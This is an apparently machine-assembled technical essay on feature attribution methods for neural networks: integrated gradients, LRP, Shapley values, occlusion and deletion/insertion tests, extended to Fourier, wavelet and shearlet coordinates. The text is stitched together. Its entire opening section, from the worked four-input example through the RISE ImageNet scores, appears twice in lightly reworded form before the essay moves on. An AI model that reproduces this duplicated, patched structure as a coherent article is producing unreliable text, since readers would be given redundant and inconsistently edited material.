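# Comparing feature attribution methods fairly across input, frequency and learned feature spaces

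## What attribution methods do and how deletion tests score them

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine learning model. It takes a trained model f and one input x, and scores each feature of x by its contribution to f(x). For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heatmap over the image. For an audio classifier, they may be points in time or frequencies. Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

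People choosing an attribution method need a test of its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores match the features' actual effect on the model. The usual test removes the highest-scored features and measures how much the model's output falls. This is workable, with some known weaknesses, when every method scores the same kind of feature. The results are much harder to interpret when one method scores pixels and another scores frequencies.

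### The main methods on one small model

Consider a network with four inputs and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 4x₁ + 5·max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) + 10x₄

For the input x = (1, 1, 1, 0.1), f(x) = 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. The middle term acts as a logical AND, adding 5 when x₂ and x₃ are both 1 and nothing when either is 0. When all four features are 0, the output is 0.

The gradient method, also called sensitivity, scores a feature by the slope of the output, Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, often with the sign dropped. Here it gives (4, 5, 5, 10). It ranks x₄ first, even though x₄ adds only 1 to the output, because a slope measures how much a small change in the feature would change the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that partial derivatives indicate what would make an image more or less car-like, rather than which parts of it are evidence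 for a car.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and gives (4, 5, 5, 1).

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", to x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

From a zero baseline, the hidden unit is inactive for the first half of the line, so x₂ and x₃ each score 5 × ½ = 2.5, and the full set of scores is (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 10, a property called completeness. Averaging the gradient along the line matters most where the output has flattened out. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. IG assigns x the full 0.993.

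Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards, layer by layer. Each unit j distributes its relevance Rⱼ among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight into j. On the small model, this splits the hidden unit's 5 evenly between x₂ and x₃ and again gives (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). The result changes if the rule also treats the constant −1 as an input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), uses that version, which would give x₂ and x₃ 5 each and the constant −5.

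Shapley-value methods come from game theory. They add the features one at a time in every possible order, and feature i's score is the average change in output when it is added. Adding x₂ raises the output by 5 in the half of all orders where it comes after x₃, and by nothing in the rest, so the scores are again (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, so practical versions estimate the scores by sampling.

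Occlusion removes one feature or patch and records the drop in the output, Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i). It gives (4, 5, 5, 1), which sums to 15 because the joint contribution of x₂ and x₃ is counted twice.

Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, so it has no counterpart on this model. It takes the feature maps Aᵏ of a late convolutional layer, weights each by αₖ, the gradient of the class score averaged over that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). It then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image.

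Most of the differences between methods come from nonlinearity. Samek and colleagues proved in a 2020 review that occlusion with zeros, Shapley values, IG from zero and the basic LRP rule all return wᵢxᵢ for a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. In the small model, these methods differ only on the AND term.

### Why a test is necessary

Both 2.5 and 5 are defensible scores for x₂, even when we can see the whole formula. Judging which score is right is harder for a deep network. According to the same review, building ground-truth explanations would require an expert who already understands how the network reaches its decisions, but the explanations are meant to provide that understanding.

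Human annotations are a poor substitute. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. An attribution map that correctly highlights the road scores lower against a human-drawn box around the car. The 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues has a similar example with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it leaves out the missing strokes on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

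Samek and colleagues proposed using the model itself to evaluate attribution scores, by perturbing regions of the image in order of their scores. Petsiuk and colleagues gave this procedure the form and names that most later work uses.

### The deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution scores for x and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Record the model's output on the intact input.
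3. Replace the next N features in the ranking with a value that stands for absence, such as zero, and run the model again.
4. Repeat until no features remain, recording the output each time.
5. Plot output against the fraction of features removed and take the area under the curve (AUC).

A low AUC is good because it means the output collapsed early. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and adds features from the highest score down, so a high AUC is good. A benchmark averages either AUC over many inputs.

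Here are both tests on the small model, with zero as the replacement value, one feature changed per step, and outputs divided by 10 before taking the area. When x₂ and x₃ tie, x₂ goes first.

| Method | Scores | Order of removal | Output during deletion | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 5, 5, 10 | x₄, x₂, x₃, x₁ | 10, 9, 4, 4, 0 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Gradient × input, occlusion | 4, 5, 5, 1 | x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄ | 10, 5, 5, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
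| IG, LRP, Shapley | 4, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 10, 6, 1, 1, 0 | 0.325 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the scaled curve is 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0. Its four segments have average heights of 0.8, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, which sum to 1.3. Each segment is a quarter wide, so the area is 0.325. Insertion in the same order gives outputs of 0, 4, 4, 9, 10 and, after scaling, an area of 0.55.

IG, LRP and Shapley score best of the methods on both tests. The tests use only the order of the scores, so gradient times input and occlusion are not directly penalized for overshooting the true total by half. The order x₂, x₁, x₄, x₃ has a deletion AUC of 0.275, the lowest and therefore best that any order can reach on this model. No method that treats interchangeable features alike can produce this order, because x₂ and x₃ must receive equal scores and x₁ and x₄ cannot fall between them. On insertion, the same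 order scores only 0.35, behind both IG and occlusion, even though the model and replacement value are the same.

The score also depends on when deletion stops. On the small model, stopping after one feature would leave outputs of 9, 5 and 6 for the three rows of the table, and gradient times input would beat IG. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) remove at most 15% of the pixels, on the grounds that heavily altered images stop resembling the training data and the model's response to them becomes less informative. They average the output over the deletion steps. They also run the test in the opposite direction, removing the least relevant features first, where a high value is good.

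Published results show the same sensitivity on real networks. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the original comparison on ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 classifier. Their own method, RISE, scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that leave it visible, and it had the best deletion AUC at 0.108. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on perturbed copies of the image, had 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and sliding-window occlusion 0.142. Insertion ranked the four in the same order, from 0.727 for RISE down to 0.662 for occlusion. LIME and Grad-CAM differ by only 0.0015 on deletion, so I would not read much into their relative position.

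## What attribution methods do and how deletion tests score them

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a trained machine learning model f by giving each feature of the input x a score for its contribution to f(x). For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heatmap laid over the picture. For an audio classifier, the features may be points in time or frequencies. The many existing methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

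Anyone choosing a method therefore wants a test of its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores match the features' effect on the model. The usual test removes the highest-scored features and measures how much the model's output falls. The test is workable, with some known weaknesses, as long as every method scores the same kind of feature. The results are much harder to interpret when one method scores pixels and another scores frequencies.

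### The main methods on one small model

Consider a network with four inputs and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 4x₁ + 5·max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) + 10x₄

At the input x = (1, 1, 1, 0.1), f(x) = 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. The middle term behaves like a logical AND, adding 5 when x₂ and x₃ are both 1 and nothing when either is 0. When all four features are 0, the output is 0.

The gradient method, also known as sensitivity, scores a feature by the slope of the output, Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, often ignoring the sign. Here it gives (4, 5, 5, 10), ranking x₄ highest although x₄ adds only 1 to the output, because a slope measures how much a small change in a feature would change the output. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains that partial derivatives indicate what would make an image more or less car-like, not what in the image is evidence for a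 car.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and gives (4, 5, 5, 1).

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", to x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

From a zero baseline, the hidden unit is inactive for the first half of the line, so x₂ and x₃ receive 5 × ½ = 2.5 each and the scores are (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). They sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 10, a property known as completeness. The averaging matters most where the output has flattened out. An example from Sarpong and Commey is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, and IG recovers all of it, even though the slope at 1 is only 0.034.

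Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards, layer by layer. It divides each unit j's relevance Rⱼ among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so unit i receives Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight into j. On the small model this splits the hidden unit's 5 evenly and again gives (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). The split depends on the details of the rule, however. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) counts the constant −1 as one more input, and its basic rule would give x₂ and x₃ 5 each and the constant −5.

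Shapley-value methods come from game theory. They add the features one at a time in every possible order, and feature i's score is the average change in output when it is added. Adding x₂ raises the output by 5 in the half of the orders where x₃ is already present, and has no effect in the other half. The scores are therefore (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1) again. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, so practical versions estimate the average by sampling.

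Occlusion removes one feature or patch and records the drop in output, Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i). It gives (4, 5, 5, 1), which sums to 15 because occlusion counts the joint contribution of x₂ and x₃ twice.

Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, so it has no counterpart on this model. It takes the feature maps Aᵏ of a late convolutional layer, weights each by αₖ, the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over the map's positions, and keeps the positive part of the sum, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). It then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image.

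Much of the disagreement comes from nonlinearity. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues shows that for a purely linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, occlusion with zeros, Shapley values, IG from zero and the basic LRP rule all return wᵢxᵢ. In the small model, these methods differ only in how they attribute the AND term.

### Why a test is necessary

Both 2.5 and 5 are defensible scores for x₂, even when the whole formula is known. Finding the right score is harder for a deep network. According to the same review, building ground-truth explanations would require an expert who already understands how the network reaches its decisions, which is what the explanation is supposed to provide.

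Human annotations are a poor standard for scoring attribution maps. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. An attribution map that correctly highlights the road scores lower against a human-drawn box around the car. Samek and colleagues (2015) give a similar example with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it does not show what separates a 3 from an 8, such as the missing stroke on the left.

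Samek and colleagues perturbed regions of the image in order of their attribution scores. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores that many later papers use. Both papers measure how the model itself responds.

### The deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution scores for x and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Record the model's output on the intact input.
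3. Replace the next N features in the ranking with a value that stands for absence, such as zero, and run the model again.
4. Repeat until no features remain, recording the output each time.
5. Plot output against the fraction of features removed and take the area under the curve (AUC).

A low AUC is good because it means the output fell sharply early on. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and adds features from the highest score down, so a high AUC is good. A benchmark averages either AUC over many inputs.

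The table shows the results of both tests on the small model. Both tests use zero as the replacement value and change one feature per step, and outputs are divided by 10 before the area is computed. When x₂ and x₃ tie, x₂ goes first.

| Method | Scores | Order of removal | Output during deletion | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 5, 5, 10 | x₄, x₂, x₃, x₁ | 10, 9, 4, 4, 0 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
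| Gradient × input, occlusion | 4, 5, 5, 1 | x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄ | 10, 5, 5, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| IG, LRP, Shapley | 4, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 10, 6, 1, 1, 0 | 0.325 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the scaled deletion curve is 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0. Its four segments have average heights of 0.8, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, which sum to 1.3. Each segment is a quarter wide, so the area is 0.325. For insertion in the same order, the output is 0, 4, 4, 9, 10, and the area under the scaled curve is 0.55.

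Of the methods, IG, LRP and Shapley score best on both tests. The tests use only the order of the scores, so occlusion is not directly penalized for overshooting the true total by half. The order x₂, x₁, x₄, x₃ has a deletion AUC of 0.275, the lowest that any order can reach on this model. No method that treats interchangeable features alike can produce this order, because x₂ and x₃ must receive equal scores and x₁ and x₄ cannot fall between them. With the same model and replacement value, it scores only 0.35 on insertion, behind both IG and occlusion, so the best possible order under deletion can be mediocre under insertion.

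The stopping point also affects the scores. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) remove at most 15% of the pixels, on the grounds that heavily altered images drift away from the original data and make the result less representative, and they average the output over the steps taken. On the small model, stopping after one feature would leave outputs of 9, 5 and 6 for the three rows of the table, and gradient times input would beat IG.

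On real networks the two tests sometimes agree. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 classifier. Their own method, RISE, scores a pixel by the classifier's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. RISE had the best (lowest) deletion AUC, at 0.108. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on perturbed copies of the image, had 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and sliding-window occlusion 0.142. The four methods ranked in the same order on insertion, from 0.727 for RISE down to 0.662 for occlusion. The deletion gap between LIME and Grad-CAM is only 0.0015, which is weak evidence that LIME is better.

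Later work found that the deletion and insertion tests favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion probes the model close to the original image, while insertion starts from a black image far from it, so deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. Both papers prefer deletion, but they also propose methods that trail RISE on insertion (in the Sobol paper, 0.31 to 0.37 against 0.44 to 0.55), so this preference favours their own methods. The point about distance still holds. For time series, *TimeREISE* (2022) also reports opposite results on the two tests, but explains them by saying that noisy, spiky gradient maps suit insertion. This is hard to reconcile with the claim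 that insertion favours spread-out maps, and which shape of map it rewards seems unsettled.

A fast early fall in the class score is also ambiguous. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran a deletion test on occlusion, IG and LRP. The score fell by far the most steeply at first under IG, then levelled off. Deleting the 10% of pixels that IG ranked highest in a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog removed most of the class score but left the image looking almost intact. IG had found pixels to which the network was highly sensitive without identifying the whole pattern behind the prediction, and deleting those pixels in effect created an adversarial example. An AUC that depends mostly on the first steps will still give IG a good score.

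### What "the top 5%" means in different spaces

So far every method has scored the same four features, but explanations can also use different feature spaces, meaning different sets of coordinates for the same input. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classifies a speaker's sex from a raw recording. In time coordinates, LRP spreads relevance fairly evenly over the loud part of the signal, and no strategy is visible. In frequency coordinates, the relevance is concentrated at a fundamental frequency between 180 and 200 Hz and its harmonics, which is typical of female voices. The first map assigns relevance to instants, while the second assigns it to oscillations that run through the whole recording.

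The recordings have 8,000 samples each. Removing the top 5% of time points silences 400 samples and leaves the other 7,600 unchanged. A real signal of that length has 4,001 distinct frequencies, so removing the top 5% of those takes out about 200 frequency components and can alter every sample. Removing the top 5% of features inside the network changes an internal state and leaves the recording unchanged. Deletion curves plot "fraction removed" on the horizontal axis in all three cases, but the same fraction is a different intervention in each. The central problem in comparing attribution methods across spaces is therefore that a lower AUC in one space may reflect a more destructive kind of removal rather than a better explanation.

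Researchers have adapted the test to other units before. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) removes one mid-level image feature at a time, instead of a fixed 9 × 9 block of pixels, and plots the results relative to a random order. It still removes each feature by overwriting pixels with noise. Three years later, Vielhaben and colleagues knew of no technique for comparing explanations in different units, such as time and frequency, so they extended the deletion test to compare them.

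It helps to separate three questions that such comparisons tend to merge:

- Which method is best within one space? Here the space stays fixed and only the method varies, as in the ImageNet comparison of RISE, LIME and occlusion.
- Which space suits a given model best? Here the method stays fixed, for example LRP on the voice classifier in time and then in frequency. The answer may well differ for a model trained on spectrograms.
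- Which pair of method and space explains the model best? Here both vary at once.

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes FreqRISE, which applies RISE in frequency and time-frequency coordinates, and FLEXtime, which learns a mask over whole frequency bands. FreqRISE and RISE, compared on the same audio model, differ mostly in feature space. FLEXtime and IG over time points differ in method, feature space and unit size, so any of these could explain why one scores better. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, their perturbations and the other choices behind the scores. The same reasoning applies to the feature space, although they do not list it among those choices.

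An obvious remedy is to run every method in every space. This would let us compare methods within each space, subject to the weaknesses of the test already described. Comparing one method's scores across spaces would still be a problem, because the score in each space comes from a different intervention on the model.

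## How attributions are computed in frequency, wavelet and learned coordinates

Running every method in every space requires a way to score features that the model does not take as input. A network trained on raw audio accepts 8,000 samples and has no input for "200 Hz". The usual solution is to put an inverse transform in front of the network. Let z = T(x) be the new coordinates and T⁻¹ the map back to the signal. Then

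f(x) = f(T⁻¹(z)) = g(z)

The function g uses the same weights as f and gives the same output for the same signal, but its inputs are frequency or wavelet coefficients. Attribution methods that work on f can therefore run on g without retraining the model.

For most transforms in this section, T⁻¹ is linear. Each sample is then a weighted sum of coefficients, xₙ = Σₖ Sₙₖzₖ, where column k of S is the wave or wavelet that coefficient k controls. The chain rule gives

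∂g/∂zₖ = Σₙ Sₙₖ ∂f/∂xₙ

so the slope for a frequency is a weighted sum of the slopes for the time points.

### One function in two sets of coordinates

Take f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline, both inputs equal α, so each slope is also α, and IG gives

R₁ = R₂ = 1 · ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5

Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees (the sign of v is a matter of convention):

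u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

In these coordinates f = (u² − v²)/2, and the input (1, 1) becomes (√2, 0). IG gives

Rᵤ = √2 · ∫₀¹ √2α dα = 1, Rᵥ = 0

If x₁ and x₂ are two successive samples of a signal, u measures their mean and v their difference. u and v are the coefficients of both the two-point Fourier transform and the Haar transform, the simplest wavelet transform.

Both maps sum to 1, the change in output from the baseline, but (0.5, 0.5) divides it between the two samples and (1, 0) divides it between their mean and difference. Neither map is a corrected form of the other. Rotating the coordinates by θ gives shares of (1 + sin 2θ)/2 and (1 − sin 2θ)/2, or 0.93 and 0.07 at 30 degrees.

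The attribution to v is zero because this input has no difference between its samples, but the model's output still depends on v. The input (2, 0) has the same mean as (1, 1) but an output of 0. Changing coordinates can also change the signs of attributions. At (2, 1) the output is 2, and IG gives (1, 1) for the samples but (2.25, −0.25) for the mean and the difference.

### The virtual inspection layer

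Vielhaben and colleagues call the added pair of layers, T followed by T⁻¹, a virtual inspection layer. Their main version, DFT-LRP, combines LRP with the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which writes a signal of N samples as a sum of N waves. Wave k has amplitude rₖ and phase φₖ.

1. Run LRP on the unchanged network to get a relevance Rₙ for each time point.
2. Compute the DFT of the signal.
3. Treat the inverse DFT as one more linear layer below the input. For a real signal it reads xₙ = (1/√N) Σₖ rₖ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ), so each term of the sum is the contribution of frequency k to time point n.
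4. Divide each Rₙ among the frequencies in proportion to those contributions, and add up what each frequency receives.

The result is

Rₖ = (rₖ/√N) Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) · Rₙ/xₙ

The paper derives this by scoring the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient separately and adding the two scores. Its final formula has a minus sign before φₖ and omits 1/√N, but the version above follows from the paper's own inverse transform.

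Total relevance stays the same. Summing Rₖ over all frequencies puts the whole inverse DFT in front of Rₙ/xₙ, and the inverse DFT equals xₙ, so

Σₖ Rₖ = Σₙ xₙ · Rₙ/xₙ = Σₙ Rₙ

The code adds a small constant to xₙ to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is approximate. The formula needs only the ratio Rₙ/xₙ, which is the slope for gradient times input and the average slope for IG from a zero baseline, so the same step converts their attributions to frequency coordinates. In the two-sample example, the ratio is 0.5 at both points, and the formula gives 1 for the mean and 0 for the difference, as before.

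A plain DFT map shows which frequencies mattered but not when. The time-frequency version cuts the signal into windows and takes a DFT of each one. If wₘ(n) is the weight of window m at time n, and Wₙ is the sum of those weights over all windows, then

Rₘₖ = (rₘₖ/√N) Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₘₖ) · Rₙ/(Wₙxₙ)

The total relevance is again conserved for any set of windows that covers the signal. The relevance of window m, summed over its frequencies, is Σₙ (wₘ(n)/Wₙ)Rₙ, so overlapping windows share the relevance of the time points they have in common. For each window's total to match the relevance of its own stretch of signal, the windows must not overlap. Without overlap, smooth windows would lose the signal at their edges, where they fade to almost zero, so the windows have to be rectangular and placed end to end.

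The sharp edges of rectangular windows add frequencies that were not in the signal, which is called spectral leakage. Rectangular windows separate close frequencies of similar strength well, but leakage from a strong frequency can hide a weak one. Smoother windows reduce leakage, which makes weak frequencies easier to detect but close frequencies harder to separate.

The width of the window also affects the attributions. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a synthetic signal. With the plain DFT, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies. With windows a tenth, a quarter and a half as long as the signal, the share was 36%, 67% and 80%, respectively. These signals did not change over time, so the test measures the frequency resolution lost with short windows but not any benefit from their finer time resolution.

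One use of the method was to look for shortcuts that a network had learned. In one case, the shortcut was planted deliberately by adding noise to every spoken "zero" in the training data. The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. In the time map, the only visible sign of the shortcut was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency map, relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

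The paper's second case is less secure. For a heartbeat classifier, the largest relevance fell on frequency zero, the mean of the signal, in 44.3% of test samples, and the paper concludes that the classifier relies on the mean instead of the features a cardiologist would use. The two-sample example gives reason for caution, because all the relevance there falls on the mean even though the output depends just as much on the difference between the samples. A more direct test would be to shift the mean of a heartbeat and rerun the classifier.

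### Gradients and IG on wavelet coefficients

A wavelet is a short oscillation with a position and a scale, so its coefficient describes a pattern of a certain size in a certain place. The discrete wavelet transform splits a signal into a coarse version and the detail lost in making it, then splits the coarse version again, and so on. For images, each level has separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

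The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) applies gradient methods to these coefficients. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, define three versions:

- The plain version takes the size of the slope, |∂g/∂zₖ|.
- The SmoothGrad version adds random noise to the input several times, transforms each noisy copy, and averages the slopes.
- The IG version applies IG to the coefficients, starting from baseline coefficients z′.

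Software can compute attributions in all three coordinate systems by transforming the input, applying the inverse transform before the network and taking the gradient with respect to the coefficients. For an orthonormal wavelet, the transpose of the inverse transform is the forward transform, so the gradient in wavelet coordinates can be computed directly as the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* uses the same fact to extend virtual inspection layers to wavelets. It transforms both the signal and the ratio Rₙ/xₙ, then multiplies the results coefficient by coefficient.

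The IG version inherits completeness because it is ordinary IG applied to g. Kasmi and colleagues say that completeness requires a smooth wavelet and rule out the Haar wavelet because it has jumps, but this appears to be a mistake. The proof needs T⁻¹ to be differentiable with respect to the coefficients, and it is for any wavelet, because T⁻¹ is a weighted sum of the coefficients. The two-sample example uses a Haar transform, and its scores add up to exactly 1.

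Kasmi and colleagues recommend the IG version of WAM for comparing scales and the SmoothGrad version for finding important places within a scale. They averaged IG scores by scale over 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that ordinary ResNets relied more on fine scales than ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples, which agrees with earlier work on robustness.

Part of any such scale profile may come from the images, because the IG version multiplies each slope by the coefficient's size, and coarse coefficients are usually much larger in photographs. Resetting a network's layers to their initial values changed the IG maps less than the SmoothGrad maps. The paper explains this by the preference for low frequencies that even untrained networks have, but the multiplication would have the same effect. It cannot explain a difference between two networks on the same photographs, so the comparison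 of ResNets is safer than the profile of a single network.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the rotation example. Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets had the same insertion and deletion scores on images, to eight decimal places. Changing the wavelet changes the coefficients and the part of the image that each one controls, so the scores should differ at least slightly. The wavelet setting may not have had any effect in the code, which is worth checking before treating this result as evidence that the choice of wavelet does not matter.

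### Complex coefficients and a wider choice of transforms

Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, zₖ = pₖ + jqₖ, and IG was defined for real inputs. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend it with a method they call Cross-domain IG. They treat the real and imaginary parts as two real inputs, apply IG to both and add the results:

Rₖ = ∫₀¹ [(pₖ − p′ₖ) ∂g/∂pₖ + (qₖ − q′ₖ) ∂g/∂qₖ] dα

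The paper also gives this as 2∫ Re[(zₖ − z′ₖ) ∂g/∂zₖ] dα. The factor of 2 cancels the ½ in the usual definition of a complex derivative, ∂/∂z = ½(∂/∂p − j∂/∂q). Completeness still holds because this is IG on a real-valued function with twice as many inputs.

Kechris and colleagues show in an appendix that, for the DFT, Cross-domain IG is equivalent to a virtual inspection layer combined with IG. (Their final line has a stray factor of 2, which would double the total.) The two methods should therefore have equal benchmark scores. They report scores of 0.19 and 0.252 on spoken digits, but they copied the second figure from another paper, so differences in set-up probably explain the gap.

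The method's main advantage is that it works with many transforms. Kechris and colleagues apply it to six, including independent component analysis (ICA), which separates a multichannel recording into statistically independent sources, and a decomposition of time series into trend and season. Because of completeness, the scores are in the units of the output. For one forecast by TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, the trend contributed 7.5 units and the season −1.96. For a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, they show one accurate estimate and one that was wrong by about 27 beats per minute. The accurate estimate relied on the heart's frequency and its second harmonic, while the wrong one relied on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

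Their theoretical example is weaker support. They build a small network from a low-pass and a high-pass filter, feed it a pure wave, and prove that IG gives the wave's frequency a score proportional to the filter's gain there. But only that frequency differs from the zero baseline, and IG gives unchanged features a score of zero, so by completeness that frequency receives the whole output as its score in any network. An input with several frequencies would test the method better.

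Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen transform still produces clean-looking maps, which may mislead. Satisfying completeness does not rule this out, because completeness holds in all of these coordinate systems.

### When the transform is nonlinear

If T is linear, a straight line in z is also a straight line in x. IG then passes through the same signals in both spaces if the baselines match. The virtual inspection layer can therefore start from existing time-domain scores without running the network again.

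A nonlinear transform bends the path. Polar coordinates show the effect on the same function. With length r and angle φ, x₁x₂ = ½r² sin 2φ, and the input (1, 1) has r = √2 and φ = 45°. Suppose the baseline is r = 0 and φ = 0. Halfway along the straight line in polar coordinates, the length is 0.71 and the angle is 22.5°, which is the point (0.65, 0.27). The straight line in x would have passed through (0.5, 0.5). IG along the curved route gives

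R_r = 8/π² ≈ 0.81, R_φ = 1 − 8/π² ≈ 0.19

The total is still 1, because the change in f between two points does not depend on the route. But the route affects how that total is divided among the coordinates, because IG averages slopes over the signals along it. Time-domain scores are therefore no longer enough, and IG has to be run again through the inverse transform.

The baseline can also become ambiguous. A vector of length zero has no particular angle, so r = 0 with φ = 45° describes the same baseline signal. If the path starts there, the angle never changes, and the scores become 1 for length and 0 for angle, even though the signal, the baseline signal, the model and the method are unchanged.

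The cepstrum, one of the six transforms in Kechris and colleagues' paper, takes the logarithm of the Fourier coefficients before transforming back. A zero baseline is therefore a different signal in the cepstrum than in time. Setting every cepstral coefficient to zero produces a single click, not silence, which has no finite cepstrum because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Searching for a mask instead

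Mask methods also work through T⁻¹, but they do not divide up the output. They look for a small set of coefficients that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. A typical objective is

minimise over m: E[d(f(x), f(T⁻¹(m∘z + (1 − m)∘v)))] + λ Σₖ mₖ

Here the mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each coefficient, ∘ is entrywise multiplication, v is a replacement value (often random noise), and d measures the change in output. The last term favors small masks.

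CartoonX (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*) fits a mask over an image's wavelet coefficients. It starts with every coefficient switched on and adjusts the mask by gradient descent for 2,000 steps. At each step, it fills the masked-out part with random noise that matches the mean and spread of coefficients at the same scale. After the last step, it multiplies the mask by the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image and inverts the transform.

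CartoonX produces a simplified picture, which should not be read as a heatmap of pixels. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large area with smooth grey, while sharp detail needs many fine ones, so any detail that remains mattered enough to the network's output to justify keeping them. The network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture he seems to be holding a baby. The search is slow, taking 45 seconds for one image compared with half a second for IG.

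Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) found in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* that CartoonX leaves blurred areas that are hard to interpret. Their method, ShearletX, adds a penalty on the total brightness of the masked image, which removes blur that the classifier does not need. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, whose stretched and tilted shapes can represent an edge with fewer coefficients.

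The paper proves that, for idealised continuous images, masking shearlet coefficients cannot create edges that the original lacks. A mask over pixels, by contrast, can create new shapes that trigger the class by themselves. The theorem applies to the image shown to the user, but during the search for a mask, the classifier receives that image with noise in the masked-out coefficients.

For time series, FreqRISE averages over random masks, as RISE does, instead of optimising a mask. It doesn't need gradients, but it needs many masks (10,000 in the 2026 comparison). FLEXtime optimises a mask over frequency bands, but relies on the assumption that the relevant frequencies stay the same throughout the signal.

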